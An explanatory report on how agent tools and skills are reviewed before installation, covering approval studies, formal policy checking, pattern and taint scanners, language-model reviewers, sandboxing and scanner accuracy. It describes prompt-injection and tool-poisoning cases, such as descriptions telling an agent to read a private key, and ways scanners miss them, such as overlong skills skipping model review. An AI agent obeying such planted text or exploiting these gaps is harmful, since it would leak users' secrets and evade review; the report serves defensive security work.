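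Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Telling reviewers about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

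Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines have changed, less often approved destructive commands or requests to read secrets without careful review. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and cannot show that inspecting diffs caused the difference, but people may plausibly review more closely when they have something concrete to check.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show the raw command on a single line, which typically leaves non-technical users unable to judge the command. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people consider an action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running, but often cannot see what the agent does with data. They also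 cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

An expert with an afternoon to review six tools should do much better than someone who answers prompts in the middle of other work, but may not with ninety tools and a deadline. None of these studies measured how many bad tools experts catch before installation, so the 13.6% should not be used as an estimate of that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

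A security team can test its own reviewers by adapting Anthropic's method. Someone occasionally adds a tool with a known fault to the review list and records whether the reviewer finds it. If reviewers miss many of these faults, shorter lists may help. Baumer and colleagues suggest splitting a long review into several sessions or limiting it to new or changed rights.

### The reviewability gap in a public registry

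Felt and colleagues saw some hope in the fifth of their laboratory participants who knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, because these people could have warned others by writing reviews. Most people would have seen such warnings, since 71% of survey respondents had read some kind of review before their last installation.

Little of this seems to happen in ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of its 65,175 listings in June 2026 had no star and no comment, and only 1.72% had any comment. Yet 85.06% of the 64,324 skills whose text they could read showed evidence of at least one privileged capability. Evidence of shell commands appeared in 58% and evidence of network access in 57%. They call this mismatch a reviewability gap.

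About 84% of the readable skills that nobody had starred or commented on showed evidence of a privileged capability, nearly the same share as in the whole registry. Skills with comments showed slightly more such capabilities on average, 2.9 against 2.3. Public feedback is scarce for almost all skills, including those that could do serious damage.

Stars and comments are a weak proxy for review. A star may mean only that someone found the skill useful, and a comment may be a question about installation. Neither shows that anyone read the scripts, or which version they read. Conversely, a company's security team may examine a skill thoroughly and leave no public trace. The 77.86% therefore measures missing feedback, which is not quite the same as missing review. ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments before the June count, so Xiong and Zhang could count comments but not check whether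 they discussed security.

The 85% capability figure comes almost entirely from matching text patterns, so a web address counts as evidence of network access even if it only links to documentation. Xiong and Zhang have not yet checked this method against human labels. The figure is therefore not the share of skills that would use a privileged capability when they run.

Automated review is also easy to mistake for human review. Almost every listing (99.5%) has at least one status field from an automated review, which shows only that a scanner produced a result. Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries show which version a review covered, when it took place, what evidence it used and whether a person or a program did it. Until registries do so, a popular skill needs the same review before installation as one with no stars.

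## How automated checks work

A program can check ninety tools as thoroughly as six, but what it can establish depends on the kind of material it checks. A permission policy written in a formal language has one exact meaning, so a program can prove facts about it. A tool's description is ordinary prose, and its code may do almost anything, so programs check both with methods that find some problems and miss others.

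### Proving what a policy allows

A permission policy is a set of rules about who may do what to which resource. Cloud companies had to check such policies long before AI agents existed. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses to check access policies. Each rule in an AWS policy either allows or denies certain requests. A request succeeds only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it.

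Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. In simplified form:

X = (student ∧ exam) ∨ (assistant ∧ (exam ∨ answers))

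Y = course folder ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". To check whether X allows something that Y forbids, a program called a solver looks for a request that makes X ∧ ¬Y true. Here it can show that none exists, so Y allows every request that X allows. Y also allows requests that X forbids. Under Y, a stranger can read the answers and a student can read the class roster, although the rule about students makes the policy look carefully written.

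The same comparison can check a safety requirement. A reviewer writes a boundary policy B, which sets the maximum access anyone may have, and the solver looks for a request that satisfies P ∧ ¬B, where P is the policy in use. If no such request exists, P never allows anything outside the boundary. Testing cannot establish this, because a tester can try only some of the possible requests. AWS notes that sample questions, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, catch only obvious problems.

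Searching a policy for suspicious text is also unreliable. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy seems to accept messages from only one source. Its condition uses an operator that checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. A search for missing restrictions would find this condition and pass the policy, but Zelkova correctly reports that the queue is open to everyone.

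A solver doesn't always reach an answer. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or encounters a construct it cannot handle, and a reviewer should not count that result as a pass. In a sample of one million questions, however, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

### Formal policies for agents' tools

AWS now applies this method to agents. In March 2026 it released a policy service for its agent platform, AgentCore. According to the announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against policies written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. The gateway blocks any call that no policy permits.

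AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the checks made before a policy takes effect. A program uses the MCP tool descriptions to generate a schema listing the tools and their parameters. A policy that refers to a tool missing from the schema fails at once. A solver then looks for logical errors. For example, it can detect that a refund rule never allows anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or that a discount rule allows everything because it covers orders of at least 100 items and also orders of fewer than 100.

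The solver can also compare a policy before and after an edit. In one of AWS's examples, a policy allows bulk discounts unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The edit adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The solver reports the new version as more permissive, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it would not have received under the old policy. Someone reading the edit could easily think it made the policy stricter, because it adds a condition.

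For the customer-support agent, a reviewer could limit send_email to the customer who opened the ticket, apart from replies that an employee approves. The policy would compare the recipient with the ticket's address, which the host must look up. If the agent supplied both addresses, it could supply the same wrong one twice, and the policy would allow the email. AWS also separates trusted data from model-supplied data in its discount example, where the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model.

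The proof covers calls, not what a tool does after the gateway admits one. A perfect policy for search_customers would not stop the tool from copying customers' records to its log. The gateway checks only traffic that passes through it, so it cannot stop a command that an agent runs directly on its own machine.

A reviewer should find out whether the solver runs. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the schema check always runs, but the analysis of the whole set of policies runs only in `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` mode. In the other mode, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, the service accepts any policy that fits the schema, including one that allows everything.

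### From written requirements to a policy

Most organisations write their requirements in ordinary language, which AWS calls too ambiguous for critical security systems. A person or a language model has to translate the requirements into formal logic before a solver can prove anything, and the translation can be wrong.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares an album and writes that band members may download any track. One translation of this rule gives each user a role, such as "band member", and lets everyone with that role download the album. Members of every other band could then download it too. The solver cannot detect the mistake, because the policy matches the translated requirement exactly.

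AutoCedar therefore shows a reviewer (a person or a language model) each small piece of the translation alongside its source sentence for approval. The program then uses the approved pieces to calculate "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. A language model writes the policy, and the solver compares it with these limits. If the policy fails, the solver returns a specific request that the policy handles wrongly, and the model tries again.

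This process produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 89.0% of 200 test cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In the other 22 cases, the policy allowed or refused something that the reference did not. The proof shows only that a policy meets its target, so people still have to review the target.

The floors prevent an overly strict policy from being mistaken for a successful one. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model translated 88 rules for a medical-records agent into the policy language Cedar, and the researchers replayed recorded runs of the agent against the result. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 89, and the Cedar policies blocked all 89. The researchers present this as evidence of broad coverage, but they did not measure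 whether the agent could still do its job. A policy that forbade every change would have produced the same result. They also warn that developers may switch off protection that is too strict.

Cedar also has no memory of earlier calls, so it cannot express rules about the order of actions. Dogwood, a separate AWS language, can express such rules (InfoQ, August 2026). An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the past hour. Dogwood can also add up values over a period, which a limit on total payments requires. However, Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these conditions, so the gateway can enforce them but no solver can check them beforehand. According to InfoQ, a rule that looks correct for calls made one after another may also fail when an agent makes several at once.

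A solver can compare the set of requests a Cedar policy allows with a boundary, but it can't do this for a natural-language description such as "Send an email from the support address", which doesn't define such a set. The five methods below look for evidence of problems, and a tool may still be dangerous if one of them finds nothing.

### Pattern rules over settings, descriptions and code

A pattern rule searches for text that often accompanies a risk. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a simple example, the tool mcp-sec-audit. Its rulebook is a text file that lists capabilities, such as writing files or running commands, and gives each one a weight and the words or patterns that indicate it. For example, `subprocess.run` in Python code indicates that a tool runs other programs.

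The scanner searches a server's code and tool descriptions for these patterns and assigns a confidence to each capability it finds. It then calculates a weighted sum:

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here w is a capability's weight and q is the scanner's confidence that the tool has it. The score determines a risk level of low, medium, high or critical. For each capability the scanner also gives standard advice, such as making only the necessary folders available, preferably read-only.

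Huang and colleagues ran these rules on 491 poisoned tools from the MCPTox benchmark and detected 367, or 74.7%. The other 124 contained none of the indicators. They also report a detection rate of 100%, but this counts only the samples that contain an indicator, so it is true by definition. Since every sample was poisoned, the test does not measure how often the rules flag harmless tools.

The rules often flagged something other than the poisoning. The most common finding, with 179 instances, was that a tool could write files, which is also true of an ordinary file editor. "Prompt injection" had 87 instances. No sample scored above medium risk, and 92.3% of the scores were low. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers could automatically block critical-risk servers, but that rule would have let all 491 poisoned tools through. It would also have let through the researchers' own malicious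 test tool, which ran commands, used files and connected to the network, and scored 42.5 out of 100.

Rules can take some account of context. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill scanner from Ben-Gurion University that has 41 pattern rules. The scanner discards matches in sentences that tell the agent not to do something, in documented examples of attacks and in placeholder passwords. It also converts equivalent forms of a character to a standard form, so that an author cannot hide a word by swapping in a look-alike letter.

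Pattern rules work especially well on settings, because settings have a fixed format and few possible meanings. The Ben-Gurion scanner flags installation commands that download code over an unencrypted connection or from a numeric internet address. A similar rule could list every standing permission that lets an agent run any Python command without asking.

Rule-based checks typically miss anything the rule writers did not anticipate, such as a new wording or another programming language. When Huang and colleagues scanned nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the scanner detected both of the Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript. The rulebook includes rules for JavaScript, but the scanner cannot yet apply them. All seven servers received a score of 0.0, which a reader could mistake for a clean result. A scanner should therefore list the files it could not analyse.

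### Comparing declared with inferred capabilities

A scanner can also compare an author's description of a tool with what the code appears to do. The Ben-Gurion scanner checks whether a skill's scripts use the network, start other programs, use files or read environment variables. If the skill declares only file access but a script connects to the network, the scanner reports a mismatch.

A mismatch shows that the declaration is wrong, but not necessarily that the skill is dangerous. Gandhi and colleagues mention a Slack messaging skill that uses the network without declaring it. Sending Slack messages obviously requires a network, so the skill's author probably forgot to declare it.

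When a skill declares nothing, the scanner has nothing to compare and skips the check. This is common, since very few of the capability matches that Xiong and Zhang found in OpenClaw's registry came from declarations. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories and asked three outside analysts to judge the results, but this check contributed no findings.

Even with complete declarations, the method would not detect misuse of a declared capability. For example, postmark-mcp needed the network to send email, so declaring network access would have been accurate both before and after its malicious update. The comparison is more useful as a condition for accepting a tool, because it gives authors a reason to write down what their code needs.

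### Following untrusted values through the code

Pattern rules can find a command that starts another program, but they cannot show who chooses the command. Value-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, traces a value from its source to the operation that uses it. The Ben-Gurion scanner does this in three steps.

1. It labels each value that enters the code. An integrity label shows how far the scanner trusts the value to control an operation, and a confidentiality label shows whether the value is public. Text from a web page is public but untrusted, while the confidentiality of a password is restricted.
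2. It carries the labels through the code. If `page_text` comes from a web page and a script sets `command = "echo" + page_text`, then `command` is also untrusted. The label follows the value into functions in other files. If the scanner cannot work out what a function does, it assumes that the result is still untrusted.
3. It checks the labels where a value reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or sending data out. It recognises some protective steps, but only for the purpose they serve. For example, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page does not make it safe to run as a command.

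This method would find the same fault in the support agent's send_email that the manual review found in the code. The scanner would report a possible violation because the code uses the attachment field, an untrusted value, to choose which file to open. It would also trace the file's contents into the outgoing email. It would mark that result as unresolved, for somebody who knows the business to settle, because the code doesn't show whether the recipient is entitled to see the file.

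Value-flow analysis produced 17 findings in the 75 repositories, and the analysts confirmed 14. Gandhi and colleagues describe one vulnerability in a skill that gets a folder's path from a local server and inserts it into a command without checking it. Anyone who can influence the path can add a command of their own. A search for hostile wording would find nothing in the skill, because its author meant no harm.

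Value-flow analysis can trace values only through code it can read. The Ben-Gurion scanner follows values in Python, JavaScript and shell scripts, but misses code that a script downloads or assembles while it runs. The analysis also loses track of values that pass through the model. If fetch_page returns an attacker's text and the agent then decides to call send_email, no line of code connects the two tools. Some skills have no code to trace, only an instruction, such as to run whatever commands appear on a certain page.

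### Review by a language model

A language model can examine such instructions. The Ben-Gurion scanner gives a model the skill's instruction files and prompts it to identify which content controls each action and whether the action goes beyond what the user authorised. The model must name one of seven kinds of harmful behaviour (such as bypassing an approval), explain why the skill's safeguards do not prevent it, and quote the exact passage. The scanner discards any answer that is missing any of these three parts.

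A model reviewer can take context into account. For example, a sentence that tells the agent to treat commands from a web page as approved is dangerous as an instruction but harmless as an example of what to avoid. Gandhi and colleagues describe a skill for implementing new features in the software project Streamlit that tells the agent to use the details of an issue as the specification and to work without pausing for approval. Each instruction is reasonable for an autonomous coding agent, but outsiders can write issues, so together the instructions let a stranger direct the agent's work. The model's review produced 40 of the scanner's 59 findings in the popular repositories, and the analysts confirmed 37 of them.

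The reviewing model may receive text written to deceive it. The Ben-Gurion scanner instructs its model to treat everything in the skill as data and gives it no tools, so a deceived model cannot run a command or open a file, but it can still return the wrong verdict. Gandhi and colleagues did not test their scanner against authors who try to manipulate it, which is a serious gap for a tool meant to examine strangers' skills.

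The scanner skipped model review for 34 of the 1,587 skills because their instructions exceeded 120,000 characters. It reports when this happens. An attacker could make a skill too long on purpose, so a cautious company would refuse an unreviewed skill until someone had read it. For MCP tools, Snyk's Agent Scan has an `inspect` command that prints the descriptions without analysing them, so that a model or a person can review them.

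Scanners can miss content that arrives only after the review. The analysts examined 52 skills by hand and found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had also found. In the ninth, the program that installed the skills downloaded text from a registry, and the agent treated this text as standing instructions in later sessions. The 52 skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found something, so eight out of nine is not a reliable estimate of its recall elsewhere.

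### Running the tool in a sandbox

Dynamic analysis can catch some behavior that appears only when a program runs. After its static checks, mcp-sec-audit can start an MCP server inside a container, a common kind of sandbox. A fuzzer then calls each tool with unusual or hostile inputs, such as an extra command in a text field or a request for a file outside the permitted folder. A monitor in the operating system records which files the server opens, which programs it starts and which network connections it makes. From these records, mcp-sec-audit calculates a second risk score.

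Because the monitor watches what a program does, the programming language doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues used both methods on the nine vulnerable servers:

| Server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-system actions | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia access | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Exposed secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0.0 | 62.3 |
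| Five other servers | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 each |

Dynamic analysis flagged all nine servers, but they were all deliberately vulnerable. The test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show whether the scanner can distinguish vulnerable servers from harmless ones or flags every server that runs.

The five identical scores make the second explanation more plausible. Two of those servers demonstrated forms of prompt injection, and the other three had malicious tools, a misleading name and outdated packages, respectively. The monitor observes only what a program does, so it could not have detected a misleading name. The shared score of 60.7 may only reflect what any JavaScript server does when it starts and answers requests. In any case, the scores do not show that the scanner told the five flaws apart. Including a few well-made servers in the test would have shown what a normal score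 looks like.

Dynamic analysis most often misses behaviour that the test does not trigger. A tool may do harm only after a certain date, or only with a real customer's account. Even a tool that misbehaves during the test can look normal if the monitor records the wrong details. If postmark-mcp sent a test email, a monitor that recorded only connections would show an email tool contacting a mail service. The tester would have to read the message to find the extra recipient.

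Running the server alone reveals little about a poisoned tool description, such as the one in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the agent does the harm and the tool may work normally. To observe that harm, a tester has to connect an agent to the server, give the agent fake files and credentials, and record what it does.

The sandbox monitoring in mcp-sec-audit requires a privileged container, which has much more access to the underlying machine than an ordinary one. If a server might be malicious, it is therefore safer to test it on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value.

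### Separating suspicion from confirmation

Using several methods finds more problems, but each method adds its own false alarms. The Ben-Gurion scanner therefore works in two stages. In the first, any check can report a suspected problem, but none can mark a skill as safe. In the second, a language model receives each report with the relevant excerpts and tries to confirm or reject it.

The second stage, called validation, applies three conditions in order:

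1. The suspicious behaviour must exist at the cited place as a working part of the skill. A quoted example or a test file does not count.
2. Content that the user does not control, such as a web page or a stranger's comment, must be able to influence what the agent does when someone uses the skill as documented.
3. The result must exceed what the user authorised, for example by sending data to a recipient the user did not choose.

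The model has to quote evidence for each condition, and the scanner checks the quotations against the files. If none of the quotations appear in the files, the scanner rejects the suspicion. This prevents the model from confirming a problem with invented evidence, but it doesn't stop the model from overlooking evidence that exists.

Gandhi and colleagues measured what each part of the scanner contributes by switching parts on and off, a procedure called an ablation. They used 390 malicious and 166 harmless skills from SkillTrustBench, a public test collection, and averaged the results of five runs. In the table, "rules" means all checks that do not use a language model, including value-flow analysis.

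| Checks in use | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 68.2% | 27.7% |
| Model | 94.2% | 6.9% |
| Rules and model | 96.5% | 33.5% |
| Rules, then validation | 67.8% | 2.2% |
| Model, then validation | 95.8% | 4.6% |
| Rules and model, then validation | 96.0% | 4.6% |

Adding the rules to the model raised recall by only 2.3 percentage points, because the model had already found most of what the rules found. The rules and the model raised mostly different false alarms, so the combined false-positive rate was almost the sum of their separate rates. Validation then reduced the number of skills falsely flagged from about 56 to about 8, while the number of malicious skills detected fell only from about 376 to about 374.

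The table shows the model's recall rising from 94.2% to 95.8% after validation, which is odd because a stage that only rejects suspicions cannot raise recall. Part of the rise may be chance variation between runs. The researchers also describe the validation in this experiment as working on the whole package, so it may have done more than filter individual suspicions. That would also explain how the scanner could do so well on malicious skills, even though the second condition, taken literally, would reject a suspicion about a line that secretly copies every email to a fixed address, because no outside content influences that line.

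In the ablation, the model with validation did almost as well without the rules, which gives little reason to keep them. In the popular repositories, however, the rules produced 16 of the 53 confirmed findings. Some of those may describe the same flaws as the model's findings, so it is unclear how many the model would have missed alone. The rules are also fast, taking a median of 0.04 seconds per skill compared with 5.3 seconds for the model's review. They give the same result every time, and persuasive prose has no effect on them.

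The Ben-Gurion design partly loses that last advantage, because a language model decides whether to keep each suspicion the rules raise. If the model rejects a suspicion or is uncertain about it, the scanner leaves it out of the findings. A security team using such a scanner should keep these discarded suspicions and have a person read the most serious ones, especially for a skill from an unknown author.

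## How much automated scanners catch and how often they are wrong

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from researchers testing their own scanners. Xiong and Zhang instead tested the three scanners whose results ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, publishes: a language-model scanner, a static-analysis scanner and VirusTotal.

### Three registry scanners against human judgement

The annotators had to read exactly what the scanners had read. Xiong and Zhang had a copy of the registry's files from March 2026, and kept a skill only if its latest version in June matched that copy file by file. Of the 61,990 skills with a clear result from all three scanners, 276 qualified, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of these. The researchers sampled 180 of the 276, including every combination of scanner results, and weighted each skill so that the rates describe all 276.

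The two annotators, who had seven and five years of experience, flagged a skill if it warranted human review, even if it was not malicious. For example, they could flag an honest author's skill because the author didn't explain where it sends users' data.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 18.72% | 67.40% (56–78%) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27%) | 4.62% | 74.84% (57–92%) |
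| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 15.46% | 50.74% (39–63%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The language-model scanner found by far the most problems, but it flagged nearly one in five acceptable skills. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed almost four in five problems. VirusTotal found about as many problems as static analysis but had more than three times the false-positive rate. The precision figures are too uncertain to rank the scanners.

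The annotators also flagged 24.16% (weighted) of the skills that no scanner had flagged, or about 37 of the 154. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. A reviewer who read only the skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners would therefore have missed about a third of those 107.

Most of the concerns counted here are not malware, so VirusTotal's low recall of 25% does not measure how much malware it finds. The language-model scanner has a purpose closer to the annotators'. Across the registry it labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, so its flag also means little more than that somebody should look at the skill.

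The 276 skills are not a random sample, because a skill qualified only if its author had not changed it since March. But they do not look unusually suspicious, since at least one scanner flagged 44% of them, compared with 39% of all skills with three clear results.

### Why a majority vote does not help

Scanners rarely flag the same skills, so a registry that treated a skill as a problem only when at least two of its three scanners flagged it would pass over most flagged skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest versions of 67,453 skills from the same registry as of 31 May. The three scanners were VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that combines fixed rules with a language model. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged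 by all three. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA or for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

The 81.9% is largely due to SkillSpector flagging far more skills than the other two scanners. It flagged 32,856, almost half of the registry, while VirusTotal flagged 5,225 and static analysis 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had also flagged every skill that the other two flagged, at least 70% of the flagged skills would still have had only one flag. Cohen's kappa is better evidence of disagreement because it corrects for how often each scanner raises a flag. It was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners, barely above the 0 expected by chance.

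The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. ClawHub also uses a language model to give each skill an overall verdict, based on the scanners' results and other information about the skill. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, and SkillSpector had flagged 6.8%. Of the 25,504 skills with a suspicious verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in a skill's files. SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would allow an agent to do, and even a harmless skill can allow a lot. For example, it gave a score of 100 to a skill that copies the user's meeting notes to local files using an existing login. The skill discloses this, and ClawHub's verdict was clean.

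A model, not a person, made these verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so they are not evidence of who was right. They do show how little a majority vote among the three scanners would catch. The scanners raised 190 flags across 156 of the 206 skills with malicious verdicts, so at most 34 skills can have received two or more flags. A majority vote would therefore have passed at least 172 of the 206.

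The human labels lead to a similar conclusion. Of the roughly 107 skills that deserved a flag, the language-model scanner flagged about 65, static analysis 23 and VirusTotal 27. These roughly 115 correct flags fell on about 70 skills, so at most about 45 skills can have been flagged by two or more scanners. A majority vote could therefore have a recall of little more than 40%, well below the language-model scanner's 61%.

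Voting among scanners works when they check for the same thing, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. These three scanners check for different things, and two of them miss most of the problems the annotators cared about.

The opposite rule, which flags a skill if any scanner does, would raise recall in the pool of 276 from 61% to about 65%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 19% to about 31%. It makes more sense to follow up each flag according to what the scanner looks for. After a VirusTotal flag, the reviewer should check the files for malware. After a SkillSpector flag, the reviewer should ask whether the skill's purpose justifies the access it describes.

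### Some problems are much easier to recognise

A scanner's precision can vary widely between types of problem, which a single overall figure doesn't show. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) ran pattern rules over the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, then checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 for each of seven problem types.

| Problem | What the rules look for | Precision |
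|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | A required package with no fixed version | 0.93 |
| Token passthrough | A caller's credential sent on to another service | 0.79 |
| Unauthenticated exposure | A server that anyone on the network can use | 0.71 |
| Unvalidated fetch | A request to an address that nobody has checked | 0.71 |
| Insecure secrets | Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.38 |
| Ambient authority | Permissions broader than the tool needs | 0.24 |
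| Command injection | Outside text that can become part of a command | 0.17 |

Overall, 165 of the 294 findings were real, a precision of 0.56. The rules did best on the two problems that have a narrow, recognisable form in the code, such as a package with no fixed version, which is visible in a single line. Command injection depends on what later happens to a piece of text, such as whether it reaches the shell, and a pattern rule cannot trace that. Similarly, a very broad permission in the code may be harmless if something else restricts it. A reviewer with limited time could accept the dependency findings almost as they stand, but should expect about five out of six command-injection findings to be false alarms.

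Kraishan checked the same number of findings of each type, however common the type was, so the 0.56 is not the precision of the scanner's whole output. When he corrected each type separately, the share of servers with a high-severity problem fell from 11.14% to about 7.6%. He did all the labelling alone. He also counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

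To look for missed problems, Kraishan read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Two of them, or 1.7%, had a real problem. Even a rate this low can mean poor recall when most files are fine. The scanner had examined 248,817 files and produced only 4,719 findings. If 1.7% of the remaining files had a problem, the scanner would have missed about 4,000, and its recall would be little over 50% even if every finding were real. This estimate is based on only two files, so it could be far off, and Kraishan does not claim to know the scanner's recall across the registry.

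### Why published results clash

Some scanners appear nearly perfect in one study and useless in another. Two recent studies reported especially poor results. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing scanners, and some simple text classifiers trained for the study, on 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from 13 public collections. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on real servers that the researchers had altered to behave maliciously. By contrast, Gandhi and colleagues reported very good results for the Ben-Gurion scanner on two public test collections.

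| Scanner | Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Gurion scanner | 556 skills from SkillTrustBench | 95.9% | 4.2% |
| Ben-Gurion scanner | 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench | 91.0% | 1.2% |
| Cisco MCP scanner, offline | 1,871 recorded agent sessions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco skill scanner, offline | 1,384 skills from held-out collections | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify, offline | The same 1,384 skills | 25.3% | 49.9% |
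| SkillSpector, language model off | The same 1,384 skills | 0% | 0.6% |
| Word-based classifier | The same 1,384 skills | 95.6% | 62.4% |

A scanner that flagged items at random would have a recall equal to its false-positive rate. The offline Cisco MCP scanner did no better than chance. SkillFortify did worse, flagging harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones. Differences in settings, test sets and labels all contribute to why these results differ from the Ben-Gurion results.

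SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills on ClawHub in Koc and colleagues' data, but only three of the 1,384 skills in Wang and colleagues' test, none of them malicious. Wang and colleagues switched off SkillSpector's language model, gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text, and counted a flag only if the scanner would have blocked the skill. Koc and colleagues also counted milder warnings. The two sets of skills differ too, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 0% result in Wang and colleagues' test describes a reduced version of SkillSpector that a user may never run.

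King and colleagues also ran the Cisco MCP scanner without its optional language model, so it only checked tool descriptions for set phrases. Their poisoned descriptions used other wording, such as a supposed compliance rule that the agent must read the user's private key before any other read. A language model might have recognised these. However, 52 of the 82 malicious alterations changed only what the server did and left the tool list unchanged, so a scanner that reads only that list could not detect them under any setting.

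Settings can also cause too many flags. King and colleagues tested the standard rules of Falco, a program that watches running systems for suspicious behaviour, and it flagged every session, harmless or not. Its rules flag starting a shell or writing a hidden file, which may be reasonable on a server, but coding agents routinely do both. Flagging every session gave Falco a recall of 100%, so a recall figure is not useful without the false-positive rate.

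**Test sets.** Wang and colleagues' classifiers show this effect most clearly, because only the division of skills into training and test sets changed. The best classifier judged a skill by the words in its instructions. When the researchers split the skills at random, it wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. When they tested it on collections it had not seen in training, it wrongly flagged 62.4%, while still finding 95.6% of the malicious skills. One collection accounted for 293 of its 340 false alarms.

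Near-copies of the same malicious skill could have made the random test too easy, so the researchers also ran a test that kept each family of near-copies entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The classifier's combined score fell only from 0.932 to 0.916, whereas it was 0.665 on the unseen collections. The classifier seems to have learned what harmless skills looked like in its training collections and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious. A company's own tools will probably also be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on public collections.

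The Ben-Gurion scanner was not trained in this way, so it may not fail for the same reason. But, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, both of its test collections consist mainly of deliberately malicious skills, so they provide little evidence about how it handles honest mistakes. Its results also vary between samples from the same source. Its false-positive rate was 7.06% on all 5,520 skills in SkillTrustBench, but 4.22% on the smaller set that the benchmark uses to rank scanners.

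King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the planted attack took effect. If an agent connected to a poisoned server but never used the poisoned tool, the session counted as negative. The Cisco scanner reads the tool list before the agent acts, so a correct warning about that server would count as a false alarm. The 16.3% may therefore overstate the scanner's errors for someone deciding whether to install the server, who would want the warning.

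The researchers measured the effect of this choice on seven of their own detectors, which analyse records of a session after it ends. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Counting sessions with unused poisoned material as malicious lowered the detectors' scores by between 0.08 and 0.18 on the same sessions.

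Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another, and left them out of the test.

ClawHub's language-model scanner had 61% recall, compared with 96% for the Ben-Gurion scanner. The gap may come partly from differences between the scanners, partly from the ClawHub skills having come from ordinary authors, and partly from the ClawHub annotators having flagged anything that warranted review. Nobody has run both scanners on the same skills with the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a better scanner.

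### The Ben-Gurion scanner on popular skills

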